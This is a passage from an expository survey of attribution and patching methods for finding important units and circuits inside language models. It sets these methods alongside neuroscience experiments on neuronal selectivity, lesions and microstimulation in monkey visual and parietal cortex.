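The impossibility theorem applies to hidden units if we treat their activations as the features and the layers above as the model. However, it concerns changes near the current activation. Ablating a unit to its baseline value breaks the theorem's second condition, so the theorem doesn't rule out predicting the effects of ablations from attributions.

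Recent work has applied randomisation tests to sparse autoencoder features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features received automatic interpretability ratings similar to those for trained models. Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. Neither study tests a saliency method, but both show that a feature can look meaningful for the same reason that an edge detector's output looks like an explanation.

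Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attributions to such features in GPT-2 small. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews and scored the features using SHAP, integrated gradients and activation times gradient. Then they changed 116 features one at a time and measured the shift in the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". With a nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). But their scores correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the measured effects and didn't predict the direction at all.

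They also edited sentences so that they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a positive or negative clause, the methods scored 0.79 at picking out the changed features, where guessing would score 0.5. When they deleted the word that carried the sentiment, the methods scored 0.52.

The attributions explain the probe's output, while the interventions measure effects on the language model's output, and the probe and the language model may use different features. The weak correlations therefore don't show that the methods describe the probes badly. Dhamdhere and colleagues found much closer agreement between attributions and ablation in image classifiers, where both concerned the network's own class score.

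## Attribution to units inside language models

Most attribution to units in language models compares two prompts that differ by one word. Changing that word can change the correct answer and leave nearly everything else the same, which allows a closer comparison than a black image or an average activation, both poor substitutes for a normal input. The exact method copies activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other. Faster methods estimate the result from gradients, much as the pruning work of 1988 did.

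### Copying activations between prompts

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use a pair of prompts that ask for the country of a city, one with Barcelona and one with Beijing. *Activation patching* tests a unit on such a pair in three steps:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt, but overwrite the unit's activation with the saved one.
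3. Compare the output with that of a normal run on the Barcelona prompt.

If "Spain" becomes much less likely, the model was using something about the city that this unit carried. In symbols, let $x$ be the Barcelona prompt, $a$ the unit's activation on it and $a'$ its activation on the Beijing prompt. With $L$ as a measure of the output, such as the negative log probability of "Spain", the effect of the unit is

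$$I = L(x \mid a \leftarrow a') - L(x)$$

A unit that has the same activation on both prompts gets an effect of zero, even if the model's output depends heavily on it. Unit C in the cat network, for example, has an activation of 1 on both cats and dogs. Patching therefore measures what matters for the difference between the prompts, and Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB* that the choice of second prompt largely defines the task. For example, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". If the second prompt replaces one of these names with a random name, patching tests for units that distinguish the right name from a random one, and these may differ from the units that distinguish Mary from John.

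The direction of copying matters too. Suppose the cat network has a duplicate of unit B, so that cats score 7 and dogs score 3. Copying one B unit's dog activation into a run on a cat lowers the score to 5, and the answer is still "cat". Copying one B unit's cat activation into a run on a dog raises the score from 3 to 5, and the answer changes to "cat". The first test shows that neither B unit is necessary, and the second shows that either is sufficient.

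Replacing a unit's activation with its value on another prompt has an advantage over setting it to zero, because the unit does take that value on some input. The resulting combination of activations can still be unnatural, since the rest of the model is processing a different prompt.

Like ablation, this method needs a separate forward pass (one run of the model) for each unit. Researchers also usually count a neuron at each position in the text as a separate unit. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion such units in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). At ten passes per second, testing them all on one pair of prompts would take more than eight years.

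### The first-order estimate

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, replaces the patched run with a Taylor expansion around the unit's normal activation:

$$L(a') \approx L(a) + (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

Subtracting $L(a)$ from both sides gives the estimated effect:

$$\hat I = (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

If the unit outputs several numbers, as an attention head does, the estimate is the sum of each number's change times its gradient. With a replacement value of zero, the estimate becomes $-a\,\partial L/\partial a$, which is Mozer and Smolensky's estimated relevance. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses this version when there is no second prompt for comparison.

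One forward pass on each prompt records the activations, and a single backward pass computes the gradients for every unit. In the Chinchilla example, each pair of prompts therefore takes three passes instead of 2.7 billion.

Kramár and colleagues rank the units by estimated effect and then patch the top ones to measure their actual effect. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but an underestimate can keep an important unit from ever being found. The researchers identified two common causes of underestimates and a fix for each.

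### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An attention head compares a *query* from one position with a *key* from every position it can attend to. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If there are only two positions and their scores differ by $s$, the weight on the first is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At $s = 8$, the weight is 0.9997 and the slope is about 0.0003. If patching a key changes $s$ to −8, the weight falls to 0.0003, a change of almost −1, but a linear estimate from the slope at $s = 8$ gives a change of about −0.005.

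The fix is to compute this one step exactly, by recalculating the attention weights with the patched query or key, and then to multiply the change in the weights by the gradient of $L$ with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two extra forward passes.

The other problem arises when a unit affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. But if the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true value. To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When they block the layer that carries the indirect effect, the estimate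 in this example rises to 10. The average is no longer a close estimate of the total effect, but it is high enough to put the unit on the list for real patching.

In the largest model tested, this raised the ranks of three neurons that plain attribution patching had ranked far too low. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which fits the cancellation explanation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

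Kramár and colleagues compared methods by the number of passes needed to find and confirm the most important units in Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching did better than the alternatives, such as patching groups of units together, and the repairs improved it further. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated snippets of text than on carefully matched prompts. When neurons' effects are averaged over many prompts, they recommend attribution patching without the repairs, because cancellation depends on the prompt and mostly averages out.

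These results concern rankings, and Kramár and colleagues did not check how closely the estimates match the real effect sizes. To find out whether the filter had missed any units with large effects, they patched random subsets of the remaining units and compared the effects of subsets with and without each unit. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effects of the missed units.

Even a perfect estimate would share the limits of patching. In some language models, later components compensate for a patched one, so a unit can contribute a lot to the answer and still have a small measured effect.

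### Averaging the gradient between two prompts

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed saturation by averaging gradients along a path, as integrated gradients do. They scored connections between components instead of the components themselves. Plain attribution patching scores the connection from $u$ to $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output, $z_u' - z_u$, by the gradient at $v$'s input. Hanna and colleagues blend the numbers that represent the words of the two prompts, in $m$ steps, and average the gradient over the blends:

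$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{\partial L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the representations of the two prompts. Five steps are enough in practice. This method applies the common variant of conductance to connections.

The path also makes it possible to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities for the next word differ from the normal ones. Without a patch, the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and attribution patching gives every unit a score of 0. Mozer and Smolensky had the same problem with the slope of the training error. Blended prompts avoid it because the gradient is not zero there.

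To test the scores, Hanna and colleagues used them to find *circuits*. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is supposed to produce some behaviour on its own. One keeps the circuit's activations, replaces everything else with activations from the second prompt, and measures *faithfulness*:

$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{second}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{second}}}$$

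The three terms are the circuit's performance and the full model's performance on the first and second prompts. If these are 3, 4 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.75. A value of 1 means the circuit performs like the full model.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections between heads and blocks of neurons, the averaged gradient gave circuits at least as faithful as those from plain attribution patching. The gaps were largest on the tasks of making verbs agree with their subjects and naming the category a word belongs to. On verb agreement, circuits from plain attribution patching were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections, because the method gave too low a score to the essential connection from the input to the first block of neurons.

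The reason averaging helps is less clear. The averaged scores correlated with real patching scores at above 0.8 on every task, more closely than the plain scores did. But their errors were not consistently smaller, and the plain method ranked the full set of connections more accurately. Averaging did better mainly among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for building a circuit.

Real patching did clearly better than both gradient methods on the sentences about Mary and John, where the gradient methods' circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6. But on word categories, the averaged gradient with Kullback–Leibler divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, and real patching did not. Hanna and colleagues warn that this circuit may have left out components that lower performance, in which case it would do well without reproducing what the full model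 does.

### Changing the backward pass

Layer-wise relevance propagation changes the rules of the backward pass instead of repeating it. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the first factor of attribution patching, $a' - a$, and replace the gradient with a coefficient from relevance propagation. The forward pass stays the same, but the backward pass treats several quantities as constants:

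- *Normalisation*, which divides activations by a measure of their spread: the divisor is constant.
- *Attention*: the weights are constant, so only the content that the head moves receives relevance.
- *Activation functions* such as the SiLU, which multiplies $x$ by $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$: the factor $\sigma(x)$ is constant.
- *Gates*, where two signals multiply each other: each signal gets half the gradient.

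Without the rule for the SiLU, activation times gradient can give $x$ no credit for a nonzero output. This happens at about $x = -1.28$, where the function reaches its minimum of −0.28 and its gradient is zero. Holding $\sigma(x)$ constant at 0.22 gives $x$ credit for the whole output, since −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28. The rule for gates prevents double counting. If a gate multiplies signals of 2 and 3, the output is 6, but each signal times its gradient is also 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives each signal a credit of 3.

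Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the method in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John, and measured how closely its scores correlated with those from real activation patching. For the outputs of whole blocks of neurons in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The method was more accurate than attribution patching across the models, with the largest gains for these outputs and for the transformer's shared stream.

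A correlation of 0.006 is consistent with the good results of Kramár and colleagues, who scored neurons and parts of attention heads. Patching a whole block changes thousands of numbers, and linear estimates tend to be less accurate for large changes. Nanda had already recommended holding the normalisation divisor constant in such cases, so part of the gain may come from that rule alone.

Earlier tests of saliency maps give reason to be wary of altered backward passes. However, Sixt and colleagues' argument applies to rules that pass down only positive contributions, and the rules listed above keep negative ones. Comparing results with real patching is also a more direct test than judging how a map looks. But because the method holds attention weights constant, a unit that only determines which positions a head draws on gets no relevance through that head. The repair by Kramár and colleagues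 recalculates these weights.

### How well the scores find circuits

Mueller and colleagues built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. The tasks are the sentences about Mary and John, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. Each method ranks the connections of a model. The benchmark then builds circuits $C_k$ from the top fraction $k$ of the connections and measures how far their faithfulness is from 1, averaged over all sizes:

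$$\int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right| dk$$

A perfect score is 0, and circuits with a faithfulness of 0.9 at every size would score 0.1. Arora and colleagues, in their work on neuron circuits, later added relevance propagation for one of the models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The last column averages its scores over the five sets of questions:

| Method | Cost per pair of prompts | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, colours | Llama 3.1, average |
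|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | none | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | one forward pass per connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | too slow |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gradients averaged between prompts | about 5 times as much | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Gradients averaged between activations | about 5 times as much for every layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
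| Relevance propagation | 2 forward passes, 1 backward | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.08 |

All the gradient methods do far better than chance, but none is best in every case. Averaging helped a lot with names in Qwen-2.5 but gave no overall improvement in Llama 3.1. Arora and colleagues call relevance propagation the best method on the benchmark. It came first or tied for first on three of the five sets, but its rounded average is the same as that of plain attribution patching.

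More surprisingly, exact patching did badly in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it was so slow. Exact patching also tests connections one at a time, so it misses redundancy like that of unit B and its duplicate. A method can therefore closely match the results of single patches and still build poor circuits.

The benchmark also includes a small model trained to carry out a known circuit, so researchers can check the scores against the correct answer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, attribution patching scored 0.73 and averaging between activations scored 0.81. Exact patching scored 0.28, and a random ranking happened to score 0.44.

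Like Neuron Shapley's comparisons by removal, this benchmark favours methods that resemble its own test. The test replaces activations with those from a second prompt. As Mueller and colleagues expected, scores computed by replacing activations with averages did worse (0.29 instead of 0.03 for names in GPT-2 small, where lower is better).

### Neurons and sparse autoencoder features

Heads and blocks are few enough to patch one by one, but a block of thousands of neurons may do many things at once, so scoring smaller units gives a more specific answer. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022) is an early example. Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single facts in the language model BERT, which had to complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They raised neurons' activations from zero to their actual values, added up the gradients of the correct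 answer's probability along the way, and kept the neurons that scored highly for many wordings of the same fact. Setting these *knowledge neurons* to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but not that they store the fact, since a neuron that only passes the fact along could have the same effect.

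Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also score sparse autoencoder features. The autoencoder splits an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a sum:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and an activation $f_i$, which is zero for most features on any given input. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Marks and colleagues keep this error as a unit of its own, so that the sum equals the original activation exactly. By the chain rule, the gradient for a feature is the gradient for $\mathbf{x}$ along the feature's direction, and attribution patching becomes

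$$\hat I_i = (f_i' - f_i)\,\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\cdot \mathbf{v}_i\right)$$

For example, if the gradient is (1, 2) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), the gradient for the feature is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Turning the feature down from 5 to 0 should then lower $L$ by 11.

Marks and colleagues found these estimates accurate for most features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. The estimates were too low in the first block of neurons and the early part of the shared stream, so they averaged gradients between activations instead. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. This comparison favors the features because each error term counts as a single unit but can carry a lot of information. Removing the error terms from the shared stream severely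 disrupted the model.

The scores also helped repair a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained it to recognise professions from text in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. On balanced data, it was right about the profession only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. A human reviewer then read through the high-scoring features and set those related to gender to zero. Accuracy on profession rose to 88.5%, and the match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance.

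Arora and colleagues argue that the advantage of features over neurons depended largely on what counted as a neuron. Marks and colleagues had used a block's outputs, each of which mixes many neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons inside the block, each of which has its own activation function. In Llama 3.1, this made circuits about 100 times smaller at the same faithfulness. Switching from averaged gradients to relevance propagation closed the rest of the gap between neurons and features. About 200 neurons then reproduced the choice of verb almost perfectly, and ablating them removed it almost completely.

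Features also showed no advantage in a different part of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which tests whether one can locate a single variable, such as the answer a model is about to give, and swap it for its value on another question. When Gemma-2 answered easy science questions, swapping selected entries of the activation vector had the predicted result in 82% of cases, averaged over layers, compared with 70% for selected autoencoder features and 88% for directions trained specifically for the task.

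Neurons may also be easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* quotes a preliminary audit by Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire, who estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Mowshowitz cautions against comparing this directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. The features that autoencoders learn also have known defects. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers several, including features that never become active, duplicates, and sets of features that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start.

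### Attribution graphs

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic combined features with attribution to trace whole chains of steps. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a second network, a *cross-layer transcoder*, to imitate the model's blocks of neurons with sparse features. Each feature reads from the shared stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks.

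For one prompt at a time, they replace the blocks with these features, add error terms to keep the output the same, and fix the attention weights and the normalisation. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, apart from the features' own activation functions. One feature's contribution to another is therefore its activation times a fixed weight, with no Taylor expansion error. The *attribution graph* shows the features, the words of the prompt and the error terms as points, and the contributions as arrows between them.

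In the best-known example, the task is to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph has a route from Dallas to features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". As a check, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California in the original model, and its output changed to "Sacramento".

The contributions are exact only for the replacement network. Such checks are necessary because this network can reach the same output as the original model through different computations. The error terms are unexplained. Because the attention weights are held constant, the graphs also don't show why a head draws on one word and not another, a limitation shared with relevance propagation. The Anthropic researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

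Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 using ordinary neurons and relevance propagation. They kept the 257 highest-scoring neurons, picked 23 that had meaningful automatic descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

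Similar steps appeared in a different model with different units, so they are less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, based on what each seemed to respond to, and most of the 257 remain unexplained. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Nanda's team has turned to what he calls a more pragmatic vision of interpretability. He explained in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team now grounds its research in testable tasks that stand in for safety problems in today's models.

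## Selectivity in neuroscience: recordings, lesions and stimulation

Neuroscientists cannot compute gradients through a brain, so they use experiments to find out which cells matter. They record from cells to learn what the cells respond to, and they silence or stimulate cells to learn what depends on them. The class selectivity index originated in recording studies. Silencing and stimulation experiments show how far such measures can be trusted to identify the cells that matter, and the results are mixed. In one much-debated study, monkeys' decisions seemed to depend least on the cells whose activity most closely tracked them.

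### Receptive fields and tuning curves

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's firing rate, in spikes per second, corresponds to a unit's activation. The University of Oregon's *General Principles of Sensory Systems* defines a neuron's *receptive field* as the region of the retina or skin where a stimulus changes the neuron's activity. A visual neuron therefore responds to only one patch of the scene.

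Neurons in the visual cortex also respond only to certain things in that patch. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that some of these neurons respond to lines of a particular orientation. According to the standard textbook *Principles of Neural Science* (Kandel, Koester and colleagues, 2021), each of them responds to orientations within a range of about 40°, and different neurons respond best to different orientations.

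The cells that supply the visual cortex in cats and monkeys have round receptive fields and no preferred orientation. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that a cortical cell becomes selective for orientation by combining input from several of these cells, whose receptive fields lie in a row. A line along the row activates them all, while a line across it activates only one or two. Some orientation-selective cells, called *simple cells*, respond only when the line is also at the right place in the receptive field. *Complex cells* respond to a line of the right orientation anywhere in the field, so they are much less selective for position.

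A *tuning curve* shows a cell's firing rate for each value of one property of the stimulus. The value with the highest rate is the cell's *preferred stimulus*. An invented cell might have these rates:

| Orientation of the line | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second | 2 | 2 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 2 |

The cell's preferred stimulus is a vertical line, at 90°. If the rate changes linearly between the measured points, it is at least half its maximum from 70° to 110°, a range of 40°.

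A common index of orientation selectivity compares the response to the preferred orientation with the response to the one at right angles to it, which gives (40 − 2)/(40 + 2) = 0.90. The class selectivity index instead uses the average response to all the other orientations, 5.2, which gives (40 − 5.2)/(40 + 5.2) = 0.77.

Both numbers depend on more than the shape of the curve. If the cell fired 10 extra spikes per second whatever the stimulus, the first index would fall to 38/62 = 0.61, although its firing rates would differ between orientations by the same amounts. If a researcher tested only 60°, 90° and 120°, the second index would be 0.60. Even a sharply tuned cell doesn't identify the stimulus by itself, because a rate of 20 spikes per second fits a line at 70° as well as one at 110°.

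### Salience is something else

In neuroscience, *salience* or *saliency* is the property by which a stimulus stands out from its surroundings and draws attention. In their textbook, Kandel and colleagues give the example of a chain of short line segments hidden among many others. Viewers see the chain at once if the segments lie close together and form a smooth curve, but have to search for it if the gaps or angles between segments are too large. Kandel and colleagues attribute this to connections between cells with similar preferred orientations, through which the cells strengthen one another's responses along the curve.

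This kind of salience is how much a stimulus stands out from its surroundings to a viewer. It differs from both a gradient and the effect of a lesion. A curve can stand out in a picture but be irrelevant to the judgement the viewer has to make, and an image classifier may have a large gradient at a pixel that no viewer would notice.

### Motion cells in area MT

In the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey's visual cortex, over 90% of neurons are selective for the direction of motion. Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990), in *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, describe experiments on whether monkeys use these neurons to judge motion. They trained five rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and then look at one of two lights to report the direction. Some of the dots moved together and the rest moved at random. A monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to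 move together for it to choose correctly on 82% of trials.

Recordings showed that single neurons carry enough information for the task. Newsome and colleagues imagined an observer who sees only the spikes of one neuron and of a matching neuron with the opposite preferred direction, and who picks the preferred direction of whichever fires more. In one example, this observer's threshold was 4.4%, while the monkey's on the same trials was 6.1%. Like a probe, this analysis shows what information is available but not whether the animal uses it.

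Lesions showed that performance depends on MT. Newsome and colleagues injected a toxin that destroyed 2 to 3 square millimetres of MT on one side of the brain. The next day, the monkey's thresholds were three to eight times as high as before, but only for dots in the half of the visual field that this side serves. The monkey could still judge the orientation of faint stripes in the same place as well as before.

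This result leaves open what MT contributes. Newsome and colleagues point out that MT might supply only a steady, unspecific drive to another area that carries the important direction signals. Unit C in the cat network, which is equally active for cats and dogs, has a similar role.

Stimulation can separate the two possibilities, because extra nonspecific drive should not favour one direction. Salzman and colleagues tried this in 1990 and gave a fuller report in *Microstimulation in visual area MT* (Salzman, Murasugi and colleagues, 1992). They placed an electrode among MT neurons with the same preferred direction and showed the dots in those neurons' receptive field. On a random half of the trials, they applied a 10-microampere current while the monkey watched.

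The monkeys reported motion in the neurons' preferred direction more often on the stimulated trials. *Playing the electric light orchestra* (Cicmil and Krug, 2015), a review, explains that the shift appeared on easy trials as well as hard ones. The shift was also specific to the site, and moving the electrode by about a tenth of a millimetre abolished it. A current of 80 microamperes abolished it too and made the monkeys worse at the task, probably because the current spread to neurons with other preferred directions. The monkeys received a reward only for judging the dots correctly, so they had no incentive to base their answers on the stimulation.

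Selectivity and causal role therefore agree in MT, at least for this task. In the inferotemporal cortex, which contains neurons selective for faces, stimulation made monkeys more likely to judge a picture to be a face, and the effect depended on how selective the stimulated site was.

Tuned cells don't always influence judgements about the property they are tuned to. Many MT neurons are selective for depth. Stimulating them biased monkeys' judgements of large differences in depth but not of small ones, even though some of the neurons were sensitive enough to account for the monkeys' performance on the small ones. Cicmil and Krug note that negative results like this are published less often, partly because it is hard to tell whether they are valid. The published record may therefore overstate how well a cell's tuning predicts its influence on judgements.

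### Decision cells in area LIP

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) seemed even more likely to play a role in these decisions. While a monkey watches the dots, an LIP neuron's firing rate rises if the monkey is going to look at a target in the neuron's receptive field. The rate rises faster when the motion is stronger, as if it tracked the total evidence so far.

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (2016), Katz, Yates and colleagues recorded from both areas in two rhesus monkeys and then silenced each area in turn. The monkeys watched a pattern of drifting stripes for about a second and reported its overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

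*Choice probability* measures how closely a neuron's firing follows a monkey's decisions. To compute it, one takes trials with identical stimuli, sorts them by the monkey's choice, and draws one trial from each group at random. The choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial with its preferred choice. If a neuron that prefers rightward choices fired 10 and 14 spikes before choices to the right and 8 and 12 before choices to the left, the rightward count is higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.75. A neuron unrelated to the choice has a choice probability of 0.5. This is also a form of response selectivity, but for the animal's choice instead of the stimulus.

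To silence neurons, Katz and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily stops them from firing:

| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with the drug | 6 | 21 |
| Fall in the monkeys' sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Sensitivity here is the slope $\beta$ of a curve that relates the strength of the motion $x$ to the probability $P$ of choosing one of the targets:

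$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(x - \alpha)}}$$

The other number, $\alpha$, measures a bias towards one target, and silencing LIP did not measurably change it either. Suppose a monkey has a slope of 2 and no bias. At a motion strength of 1, it chooses correctly 88% of the time. Reducing the slope by 68.5% would lower this to 65%, and reducing it by 3.7% would lower it to 87%.

The drug did reach its target. Electrodes confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing, and the monkeys behaved differently in another task, where they could look at either of two remembered targets. Choices of the target on the affected side fell by about 9%, and eye movements to that side became less accurate. (*Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* (2018) later found that LIP's role in such free choices is mostly limited to choices made with the eyes.)

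Katz and colleagues also looked for signs that other neurons had taken over. Performance did not change within or between sessions in a way that suggested this. To test whether the LIP on the other side of the brain had compensated, they ran six sessions with both targets on the affected side, and again found no clear effect. They concluded that the decision signals in LIP do not appear critical for this kind of judgement and may come from elsewhere, for example as feedback from other areas.

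However, the comparison between MT and LIP is somewhat uneven. The moving pattern was in the part of the visual field served by the silenced neurons when MT was tested, but one of the two targets was there instead when LIP was tested. This was the usual arrangement in studies of LIP, but it could not show whether LIP helps to evaluate the pattern itself. According to *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025), later inactivation experiments by Freedman and colleagues show that LIP has a causal role in evaluating stimuli that matter for a task.

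### A deficit that fades within hours

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) gave the most direct reply in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys and followed performance trial by trial. The volume of cortex they silenced was about 1.5 times that in the study by Katz and colleagues. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

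All four monkeys became biased against the target on the affected side. In sessions with a clear early bias, they at first chose correctly on about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the affected side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the other side. But the bias gradually faded and had nearly disappeared by 500 trials. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

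Recordings showed that the silenced neurons had not recovered. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys also still tended to pick treats on the unaffected side. Other neurons must therefore have compensated for the silenced ones, but only in the trained task.

This can explain much of the disagreement. The median session in the earlier study had 409 trials, so averaging over whole sessions would dilute a short-lived bias. It is harder to explain why Katz and colleagues saw no such fading when they looked for it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough LIP neurons working to compensate even faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous drifting stripes gave the monkeys less reason to add up evidence over time.

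Jeurissen and colleagues mainly found that silencing LIP on one side biased the monkeys' choices, similar to the bias expected if the monkeys had come to think one answer less likely in advance. Effects on sensitivity were inconsistent, so the reply does not establish that LIP adds up the evidence. They point out that silencing one side is a weak test of this idea because the LIP on the other side still represents the evidence for both answers.

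*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that inactivating part of the superior colliculus, another area that controls eye movements, made activity in LIP build up for longer. The average firing rate just before the end of the decision rose from 20.6 to 26.4. The mechanism that stops the build-up therefore seems to act downstream of LIP.

So the claim that monkeys can make these decisions without any contribution from LIP now looks too strong. It still holds that LIP neurons had a much higher choice probability than neurons in the other area, and that silencing LIP had a much smaller effect. Similarly, some neurons in the same region respond to the number of objects in view, but *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* (2017) reports no evidence from silencing the region that it has a unique role in judging number.

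### Mixed selectivity

Many neurons have no clean tuning curve for any single property. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, that are tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task. For example, such a neuron's response to a picture may depend on which rule the animal is following.

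A small example shows why a brain might need these neurons. Under rule 1, a monkey must look right for a circle and left for a square. Under rule 2, it must do the opposite. One cell is active for circles, one is active under rule 2, and a mixed cell is active only for circles under rule 2:

| Shape | Rule | Shape cell | Rule cell | Mixed cell | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
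| Circle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Right |
| Square | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| Circle | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Left |

Suppose a later neuron adds the activity of the shape cell and the rule cell, subtracts twice that of the mixed cell, and makes the monkey look to the right if the result is above 0.5. The results for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so the response is always correct. Without the mixed cell, the last result would be 2 and the monkey would look the wrong way. No weights on the shape and rule cells alone would get all four cases right, for the same reason that a linear probe fails on units D and E.

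The mixture has to be nonlinear. A cell whose activity was the sum of the other two would add nothing, because the later neuron can compute that sum itself. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (2022) makes the same distinction and, for simplicity, uses "mixed selectivity" to mean only the nonlinear kind.

Such a cell is also easy to misjudge, because it would appear silent in recordings made only under rule 1 and look like a perfect circle detector in recordings made only under rule 2.

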